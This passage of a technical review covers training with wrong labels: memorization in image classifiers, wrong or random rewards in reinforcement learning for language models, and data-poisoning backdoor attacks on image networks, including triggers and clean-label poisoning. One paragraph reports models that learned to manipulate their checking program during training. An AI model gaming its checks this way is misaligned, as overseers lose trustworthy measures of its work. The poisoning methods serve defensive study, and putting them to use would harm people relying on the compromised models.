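| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 12 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 10 | 23 | 20.0% |

At 40% label noise, the network at epoch 5 correctly identified the digit in 96% of the mislabelled images, although it had never seen them with the right label. By epoch 200, it gave 98% of them the wrong label.

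A simple calculation explains this order. Suppose the training set has 5,000 sevens, 3,000 labelled correctly and 2,000 labelled wrongly, with about 222 wrong labels for each of the other nine digits. The 3,000 correct labels all train the network to connect the shape of a seven with the answer "7", while nothing about that shape predicts which of the nine wrong labels an image might have. So "7" quickly becomes the network's most likely answer for all 5,000 images.

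The pushes then even out. If the network gives "7" a probability of $p$, each correctly labelled seven raises the score for "7" in proportion to $1-p$, and each mislabelled one lowers it in proportion to $p$. The two sides balance when

$$3{,}000\,(1-p) = 2{,}000\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.6$$

Baygorrea and Gomes measured something very close to this. Around epoch 6, the network's average confidence in its top answer was 0.61.

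At this point the loss is $-\ln 0.6$, about 0.5, on a correctly labelled seven. On a mislabelled one it is $-\ln(0.4/9)$, about 3.1, because the remaining 0.4 is spread over nine digits. Many detectors of mislabelled examples use this gap. The network can't lower the average loss any further by using features the sevens share, so it can improve only by using details of individual images, such as a smudge or an unusual slant. Those details also affect its answers on new images, and test accuracy falls. In the table, test accuracy ends up close to the share of training labels that were correct.

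Memorizing takes more repetition than learning a pattern does. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how many epochs a network needed to fit 95% of its CIFAR-10 training labels. Their fitted curves give about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones on the full dataset. The network needed fewer repetitions of each random label when it had more of them to memorize, so it doesn't store them separately. Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks on the same random labels. The networks all agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, often with high confidence.

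### Stopping early

If the network is most accurate around epoch 5, a developer can stop training then. In the MNIST experiment at 40% noise, this early stopping would have prevented a loss of about 30 points of accuracy without correcting any labels.

The hard part is knowing when to stop. Running to the last epoch, or waiting until the training loss levelled off, cost Baygorrea and Gomes between 12 and 66 points compared with the best epoch. The usual solution is to watch accuracy on images kept out of training. With symmetric noise this works even if the labels of those images are as noisy as the rest. If a network's true accuracy is $a$, the error rate is 40% and there are ten classes, its accuracy against the noisy labels should be about

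$$0.6\,a + \frac{0.4}{9}(1-a)$$

This rises whenever $a$ rises, so both peak at the same epoch. But the calculation assumes that the network's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If both confuse the same images, copying the annotators' errors will raise the network's score on the noisy labels.

Another option is to slow memorization. Arpit and colleagues compared several methods and had the most success with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. Dropout hindered the fitting of random labels while barely affecting accuracy on real data. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, because a method can delay memorization without preventing it if training continues long enough.

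### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Soon after Zhang and colleagues' paper, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) published *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, whose title seems to contradict the earlier paper. They added randomly labelled images to clean datasets. On MNIST, a network still got 91% of test images right with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

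Zhang and colleagues replaced clean labels with random ones, so more noise meant fewer clean examples. Randomizing 90% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would leave only 5,000 images certain to keep their original label. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept every clean example and added noisy ones. In their design, a dataset with 90% random labels would have 50,000 clean examples and 450,000 randomly labelled ones. They concluded that losing clean examples does more damage than gaining noisy ones.

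The teams also differed in how much their networks could memorize. Rolnick and colleagues mostly made their noisy examples by reusing the clean images with random labels, so the same picture appeared many times with conflicting labels, which no network can fit completely. To check whether this mattered, they used fresh images for the noise on part of MNIST and got essentially identical results. But that check started from 2,500 clean images, and MNIST has only 60,000, so it can't have tested more than 23 noisy images per clean one.

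Random labels do so little harm here because they largely cancel out. With 100 random labels per clean one, the right class still gets 10.9% of an image's labels on average, and each wrong class gets 9.9%. A network that outputs exactly those probabilities has very low confidence but always ranks the right class first. Each training step averages the corrections from a batch of images, so larger batches remove more of the random part, and they did make the networks more robust. When the researchers replaced the random labels with their exact average effect, accuracy didn't fall at all as the noise increased. Theory also confirms that a learner can tolerate symmetric noise under certain conditions.

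Networks still need more training data when labels are noisy. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. This increased the training set from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. For the same amount of data, clean labels always gave better results.

The practical advice therefore depends on where the errors are. Adding a large, messy collection to a good dataset may do little harm. Errors in a dataset of fixed size are worse, because each one also takes the place of a clean example.

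Rolnick and colleagues also tested label noise that favoured one wrong class. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed high until the wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. The correct label can easily be the more common one across a dataset but not for some kinds of image. For example, annotators might label only 5% of all wolves as huskies, but including most of the distant grey wolves in snow. "Husky" would then be the most common label for that kind of photograph, and more data from the same annotators would make the network more confident in the wrong label.

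### Errors made by people and search engines

Wei and colleagues paid online workers to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then trained networks on the new labels. For comparison, they made synthetic noise that confused each pair of classes at the same rate, but chose the images to mislabel at random within each class.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic errors |
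|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | – | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | about 18% | 85.0–86.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, "worst" | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | – | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, human errors in 9% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while synthetic errors at the same rate lowered it by less than 1. Human errors at 9% did nearly as much damage as synthetic errors at 40%. On CIFAR-100 the difference almost vanished, perhaps because its classes are so narrow that the true class is already a good predictor of which mistake a worker will make.

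People probably mislabel images that really are confusing, so a network can learn the error as a rule, such as "small blurry trucks are cars", and apply it to new images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) tests this directly by comparing how strongly a network predicts an image's label with and without that image in its training data. For wrong labels, both predictions were strong more often when a person had made the error than when a program had. The networks had learned those errors as patterns and didn't need to memorize them.

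Wei and colleagues describe the same difference as networks memorizing human errors more easily. But they count an image as memorized whenever the network gives some class a probability above 95%, which can happen either because the network memorized the image or because it learned a rule.

Asymmetric noise produces a less extreme version of this. Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up, so many threes were labelled as fours. After one epoch, the network predicted the next digit for 21% of the mislabelled images. It did the same for about 19% of all images, whether or not their label was wrong, so hardly any of this was memorization. The network learned the confusion between classes from the start, so there was no clean early period in which to stop training.

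Label errors from web searches can do less harm than symmetric noise. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected pictures through Google's image search and had people check whether each one matched its search term. They then replaced clean images with wrongly matched ones at ten levels from 0% to 80%, in a 100-class subset of ImageNet and in a dataset of 196 car models. For networks trained from scratch, average accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 64.9% with web noise and 58.3% with symmetric noise. On cars, it was 77.7% with web noise and 53.8% with symmetric noise.

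Natural errors did more harm than synthetic ones in one study and less in the other. These results are compatible because the two studies involved different kinds of natural error. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10 confused its classes with one another, whereas a bad search result often shows something that belongs to none of the classes, so it can do little to make a model confuse two of them. Rolnick and colleagues had similarly found that wrongly labelled images from outside CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only about half as much as wrongly labelled images from inside it.

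In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with symmetric noise, accuracy peaked early and then fell a long way by the end of training. With web noise it fell much less, and hardly at all on the car dataset, so early stopping had little benefit. Methods for coping with noise also helped much less with web noise. On the ImageNet subset at 50% noise, the researchers' own method raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points for symmetric noise but only 2.4 for web noise.

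### What survives inside the network

A network that has memorized wrong labels gives bad answers, but several recent experiments suggest that it retains much of what it learned before memorizing them. A deep network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the final features into an answer.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks until they fitted noisy labels, then attached a simple classifier, or probe, to the inner layers. They built the probe from the same noisy labels, so it had no information that the network lacked. In all but one combination of network and dataset, a probe on some layer classified new images more accurately than the network. In the most extreme case, the probe's accuracy was almost three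 times the network's. However, they trained without the usual protections against overfitting, which made the networks unusually inaccurate.

In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that this hidden ability mostly peaks early, along with the network's own accuracy, but then declines less than that accuracy does. They also used a probe to rewrite the weights of the last layer, which in many cases improved the network immediately, without further training.

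Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the features of networks trained on clean and noisy labels. In large networks with moderate noise, the inner features were almost equally informative, and the damage was mostly in the last layer. As the researchers enlarged a network, its test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a curve known as double descent. More label noise made the peak higher, so moving from a small network to a medium-sized one on noisy data may give worse results.

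Entirely random labels normally ruin the features too, but this depends on how the network is trained. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring images during training. They tested the features by giving each new image the true class of the training images with the most similar features. This was right 76.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4% without augmentation and 40.6% for an untrained network. They argue that augmentation produces too many versions of each image to memorize separately, so the network has to find features that the versions share. The network's own answers were still useless, because its last layers had fitted the random labels.

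### Transformers and pretrained networks

Nearly all the networks discussed so far are either convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, or simpler designs. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare them with one another. There is less evidence on transformers, but they seem to memorize in much the same way.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with the normal labels. They also gave every training image a second, random label and trained an extra layer to predict it from the network's features. Training this layer did not affect the rest of the network. By the end, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The features must therefore have identified individual images, even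 though the network had no wrong labels to memorize beyond those already in ImageNet.

The researchers then penalized the network for features that revealed the random labels. This raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has only one or two examples of a rare kind of image, because the network can then classify similar images only by remembering those examples. If so, the harm from label noise comes from what the network memorizes, and suppressing memorization in general could also hurt accuracy.

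*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) examines the directions in which training examples push a network's parameters. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise, the number of distinct directions rose during training and later fell, as it did in convolutional networks. Mislabelled images contributed more of the spread in directions than clean ones, which is consistent with wrong labels pushing the parameters in many different directions. This difference between mislabelled and clean images was smaller in the transformer than in the convolutional networks.

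It is less clear whether transformers cope better with noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025) reports that they do, but it compares them with a multilayer perceptron, a simple design that is poor at classifying images. The perceptrons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments classified barely half of CIFAR-10 images correctly even with perfect training labels.

The evidence for starting from a pretrained network is stronger. Jiang and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on their noisy datasets. Average accuracy on the ImageNet subset rose to about 82% for both kinds of noise, but this overstates the benefit, since the networks had already seen those classes with mostly correct labels. The car dataset is a fairer test. Accuracy on it rose from 53.8% to 70.0% with symmetric noise and from 77.7% to 82.4% with web noise.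 Network designs that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better after further training on noisy labels.

### How the set-up affects the numbers

Except in the experiments with human labels, the researcher decides how many labels are wrong, and usually which ones. Small differences in how the wrong labels are chosen can greatly change the results. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every training image a label drawn at random from all ten digits, the network scored 10.1% on the test set. When they drew only from the nine wrong digits, it scored 0.5%, far below chance, because labels that are always wrong carry information and the network had learned to avoid the correct digit.

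Experiments also use high noise levels, often 40% or more, while the audited benchmarks mostly had estimated error rates below 10%. The human labels on CIFAR-10 give the best evidence for that lower range, but they cover one set of tiny images and come from one group of workers.

Some of the reported accuracies would be hard to reach in practice. Jiang and colleagues' main results are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, measured on clean images. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) at every noise level and kept the best. A developer whose data is all noisy may have no clean images for deciding when to stop training or which learning rate to use.

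Finally, the experiments treat the test labels as correct. CIFAR-10's estimated test-label error rate is about 0.5%, which is too low to explain a loss of 5 points but high enough to cast doubt on differences of a few tenths of a point. CIFAR-100's rate is about ten times higher. The experiments understate the harm when a network gets credit for repeating annotators' mistakes. The training labels assumed to be clean also contain errors. When Umar and colleagues trained on MNIST without adding noise, a small double-descent peak remained, and they suspected that mistakes in the original labels had caused it.

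## Experiments with wrong answers in language model training

Wrong answers can enter the later stages of language model training in three ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, so a wrong answer acts like a wrong label in an image classifier's training data. In preference training, annotators choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices, so a bad choice is a wrong label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that match a reference answer or pass a set of tests. Most of the recent evidence concerns RLVR, which developers use to improve mathematical reasoning and programming.

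### How a wrong reference answer changes training

The usual RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them. With four answers, each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the model gives four answers: 102, 102, 112 and 92.

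| Sampled answer | Advantage if the reference is 102 | If it is 112 | If it is 1,020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 102 | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 112 | −1.00 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 92 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the reference answer is wrongly given as 112, training encourages that mistake and discourages the two correct answers. It encourages 112 more strongly than it would have encouraged each correct answer under the right label, because only one answer in the group earned a reward. If the reference is 1,020, none of the four answers matches it, so they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. In an image classifier, by contrast, every wrong label adds to the loss.

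### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In 2025, several experiments suggested that reference answers hardly needed to be right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
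|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Giving any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The researchers got the wrong answers from the model itself, by taking its most common answer to each training question and keeping the questions where that answer differed from the reference.

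In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. A general-purpose Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of questions. When they instead rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer, the model reached 70.2% for a while.

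A likely explanation is that the model could already solve many of these problems and that training mostly changed its approach. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. It got 61% of those solutions right, against 28% of the ones without code. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected to this line of research on similar grounds, arguing that a gain from reinforcement learning should at least beat what simple prompting gets from the untrained model.

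Rewards set by coin toss favour no answer on average, so it is less obvious how a model could learn from them. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the model no longer improved reliably.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains,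 random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved significantly only when trained with correct answers. Correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. In their abstract, as revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

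The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists clipping, memorized test problems and the general strength of the starting model as competing explanations. More than one could be right, and all three depend on what the model had already learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards.

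### Rechecking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, randomly drew 20 of the reference answers from Shao and colleagues' wrong-answer experiment and found that eight were right, although all of the experiment's reference answers were supposed to be wrong. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

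They then had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list every valid answer to each question, and used a mathematics program and a second model to compare these lists with the supposedly wrong answers. They therefore excluded 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. The filter may have missed some correct answers, because if only 16.4% had been correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more about 1% of the time. However, they found no mistakes when they finally checked 100 of the second model's judgements by hand. Any correct answers left in the data would make their results understate the harm.

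Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME (six of the 60 problems in the two editions they used) and 8.5 points on AMC, an easier competition. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for using the required format. With one attempt per problem, it could still score slightly higher than it had before this training, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower.

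These results are closer to the earlier ones than the paper's title suggests. Shao and colleagues had measured a 5-point loss from wrong answers and had already suggested that wrong answers might work like format rewards. The new comparison supports that idea. The model could have gained as much without any answers as it did from wrong ones, so the gain is not evidence that errors in reference answers are harmless.

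The model earned rewards easily because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to produce. Its rewards averaged 149% more than with correct answers. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model becomes more confident in its mistakes and explores fewer alternatives. Its solutions also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME instead of 1,343.

To test answers unrelated to the question, Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as each reference answer. The model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training. This is consistent with the coin-toss experiment, because a coin toss rewards half of all answers regardless of content, while a random number rewards only an answer that happens to match it. They sampled 16 answers per question, so if only one matched by luck, its advantage would be $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. That would push the model very strongly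 towards a meaningless guess, which may explain why the damage was so severe.

The average loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. A loss of 1.5 points is small for benchmarks of this size, but accuracy fell with each increase in that share, which is harder to put down to chance.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong answers. PGFC adjusts the training signal for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. DAPO skips questions on which all sampled answers get the same reward and loosens the clipping limit. The other three, Dr. GRPO, TIS and SAPO, change how the algorithm averages, weights or clips its updates. None beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean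 data. PGFC assumes that errors occur at random, but these wrong answers depended on the question.

### Errors that people made

Results from mathematics problems with planted wrong answers may reveal little about ordinary annotation mistakes. Zhu and Kang therefore also tested BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that people wrote in the database language SQL to answer it. They sampled 600 training examples and corrected 372 of them (62%), with one researcher proposing corrections and another verifying them.

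Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The company Arcwise had corrected about a third of the examples in the test set, so models trained on the original data got no credit for reproducing annotators' mistakes. PGFC did not help consistently here either, and the models that used it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

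This is probably the strongest evidence in the dispute. The errors were real, and the five models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta, so the loss can't be specific to Qwen. But 62% is an extreme error rate, and the experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be with a dataset in which 5% of the queries were wrong.

### Why random flips do less harm

A month after Zhu and Kang's paper, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) published *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, whose results appear to conflict with it. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three automatic tests, and inverted the test results at random. When they inverted the results for all sampled answers to a question together, the final score stayed within 1 point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The score fell sharply at error rates of 40%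 and above.

The score was measured on only 90 problems, so the margins of error are wide. At 20% noise, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The pattern of errors also mattered. Inverting the results for just 10% of individual answers lowered the best score by about 4 points.

The main difference from Zhu and Kang's experiment is that Plesner and colleagues chose afresh which results to invert each time a question came up. Inverting a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

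$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With 20% noise, the average push toward correct answers is 60% as strong as it is without noise. It disappears at 50%, where Lv and colleagues saw training collapse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues find a similar boundary in a more general model. Learning slows but continues as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, and it reverses if the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers.

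If a reference answer is wrong and the model can produce it, the checker accepts that answer and rejects all correct ones each time training returns to that question. A dataset in which 20% of reference answers are wrong therefore differs from a checker that errs at random 20% of the time. Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to resolve most of the apparent conflict in the evidence. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that the worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment they review, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" brought accuracy down from 85.6% to 0.6%.

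Tolerance of random flips also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so findings of robustness may not hold for other models.

### Letting the model correct its own labels

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a method that copes with persistent wrong answers. They had noticed that early in training, a model's accuracy rises about as fast on questions with wrong reference answers as on questions with correct ones, because what it learns from the correct answers carries over to the other questions. Image classifiers similarly learn shared patterns before they memorize exceptions.

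After a few epochs, online label refinement starts tracking the model's most common answer to each question. It replaces the reference answer with this one if the share of samples giving it is rising and it was also the most common answer in more earlier epochs than any other.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B with 800 mathematics problems, measuring average accuracy on six benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

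| Wrong reference answers | Ordinary GRPO | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, inactive | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| 10%, active | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30%, active | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50%, active | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90%, active | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With half the answers wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement answers were right. The model improved by about 6 points at 10% and 50% noise but by only 1.7 points at 30%, which suggests that chance plays a large part in such small runs. At 90% active noise, ordinary training left the model worse than before, and label refinement only returned it to its starting performance.

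The method depends on the model's most frequent answer being right, and for the questions Zhu and Kang used, it often was not. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained only on its own majority answers improves at first, then deteriorates rapidly as wrong majorities reinforce themselves. Excluding the wrong majorities made training stable, but a developer would have to know which ones were wrong. *DE-Venus* (2026), a later training framework, adopts label refinement with stricter conditions, including that the new answer must outperform the existing label by a set margin. Yang and colleagues introduced all their errors deliberately, so their results do not show how well the method would handle mistakes like those in BIRD.

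### Errors in preferences and example answers

Researchers have published much less about wrong preferences, partly because annotators can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Lv and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 open-ended questions with human ratings of two answers each, to train reward models that agreed with the human choice 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. They trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4o and human judges compare the language models' answers to 200 questions.

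GPT-4o preferred the model trained with the 85% reward model to the one trained with the 75% reward model by a net 4 percentage points, which on 200 questions could easily be chance. The 65% reward model gave clearly worse results. However, the weaker reward models were less accurate because they had less training, and all learned from the same kind of human ratings. The experiment shows how inaccurate a reward model can be before the main model gets noticeably worse, but not how many mislabelled preferences would make a reward model that inaccurate.

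Some developers also train models to judge each step of a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset made for this purpose, are wrong.

The review's most striking result on example answers comes from researchers who fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which manipulated the program that checked them instead of solving the task. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a setting where the same trick was possible. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama 3.1 8B, cheated little or not at all. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models discovered the trick by themselves, but their real performance stopped improving and did not collapse. The experiments used too few models to give a reliable rate, but they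 suggest that a few bad examples can do damage in a later stage of training, which a developer who tests the model straight after fine-tuning could miss.

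## Experiments with poisoned images

Random label errors largely cancel out, but an attacker can design every poisoned example to train the network on the same rule, so a few dozen may be enough to change its behavior. Most poisoning experiments use image classifiers, and most of those experiments involve backdoors.

### How a network learns a trigger

In the toy dataset from the first section, the poisoned photographs show wolves with a yellow square in the corner and are labelled "husky". The network learns from hundreds of clean photographs to label such animals "wolf". The square appears only in the poisoned photographs, so the network can fit them by treating the square as a sign of "husky" while keeping what it has learned about wolves.

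In a simplified model, the network's log-odds of answering "husky" rather than "wolf" are

$$s(x) + w\,\tau(x)$$

where $s(x)$ depends on the animal, $\tau(x)$ is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not, and $w$ is the weight the network gives to the square. Clean photographs have $\tau(x)=0$, so they never affect $w$. Each poisoned photograph raises $w$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the network's current probability for "husky". All these pushes go the same way, and they fade only once the network is almost certain of "husky" whenever it sees the square. Twenty accidentally mislabelled wolves would have no such feature in common, and the network would have to memorize them one by one.

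### The first backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays another company to train a network and tests it on private data before accepting it. The company is the attacker, so it controls the training settings as well as the data. In one experiment on MNIST, the trigger was a small mark in the corner of the image, which made the network classify each digit as the next one up.

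The researchers then trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. They wanted the network to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs when a trigger was present. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. In a late layer, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

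In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested a much less powerful attacker, who could only add a few images to the training data, as a dishonest employee might, and knew nothing about the network or the other images. They attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. In one attack, five poisoned images made the network identify a photograph of one person as somebody else. In another, 57 images with purple sunglasses added digitally made it identify almost anyone wearing those sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen.

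| Attack | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each read as the next | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Stop signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop signs, bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop signs, flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Faces, one person's photograph | 97.8% | 97.5–97.9% | 100% |
| Faces, purple sunglasses | 97.8% | 97.5–98.0% | about 90% |

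A developer who checked only accuracy on clean images would accept nearly all of these networks. Testing each class separately might have caught one of them. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop largely hidden in the average accuracy.

In the attack with five images, the network only had to memorize one wrong identity, because the researchers tested the attack on the original photograph and close variants of it. The sunglasses are better evidence of a general rule, since they worked on many faces. The choice of trigger also mattered a lot. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the poisoned images to hide them from reviewers, 57 images were still enough with purple sunglasses, but with the same number, large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. With 577 images, every pattern they tried worked more than 90% of the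 time.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when someone else adapts the network. They took a network with a backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The trigger then lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points. Someone who adapted the network this way would therefore inherit a weaker version of the backdoor without handling any poisoned data.

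### Backdoors with correct labels

The poisoned images in these experiments were mostly mislabelled, so a careful reviewer could spot them. Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabelling by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) found this largely ineffective on CIFAR-10. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

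The reason, in the simplified model, is that examples the network already classifies correctly do little to teach it the shortcut. If the network already gives a husky photograph a probability of 0.98 for "husky", adding the square produces a push on $w$ proportional to only 0.02. For a wolf photograph labelled "husky", to which the network gives a probability of 0.01 for "husky", the push is proportional to 0.99, about 50 times as strong.

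Tsipras and colleagues therefore altered the images slightly before adding the trigger, making them hard for a network to recognise while a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean images didn't visibly change. The network's loss on the poisoned training images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training, so the network had relied on the trigger and learned little from the rest of the image.

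The attack needed more poisoned images when it was hidden. With a fainter trigger and ordinary data augmentation during training, it needed at least 300, whereas the mislabelled version had worked very well with about 75. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports the same pattern, with clean-label backdoors needing a higher poison rate and succeeding less often.

### Making one chosen image fail

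Some attackers can't add a trigger to the input, or don't need to. For example, someone might only want a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that correctly labelled poisoned images can cause this kind of targeted error when a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network.

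In one experiment, researchers used a network that distinguished dogs from fish. To make it misclassify a chosen fish, they altered a photograph of a dog so that it still looked like a dog to people, but the network computed nearly the same features for it as for the fish. Training the network on this photograph, labelled as a dog, moved the boundary between the classes enough to put the fish on the wrong side. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 chosen images, adding one poisoned photograph each time, and it always worked. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

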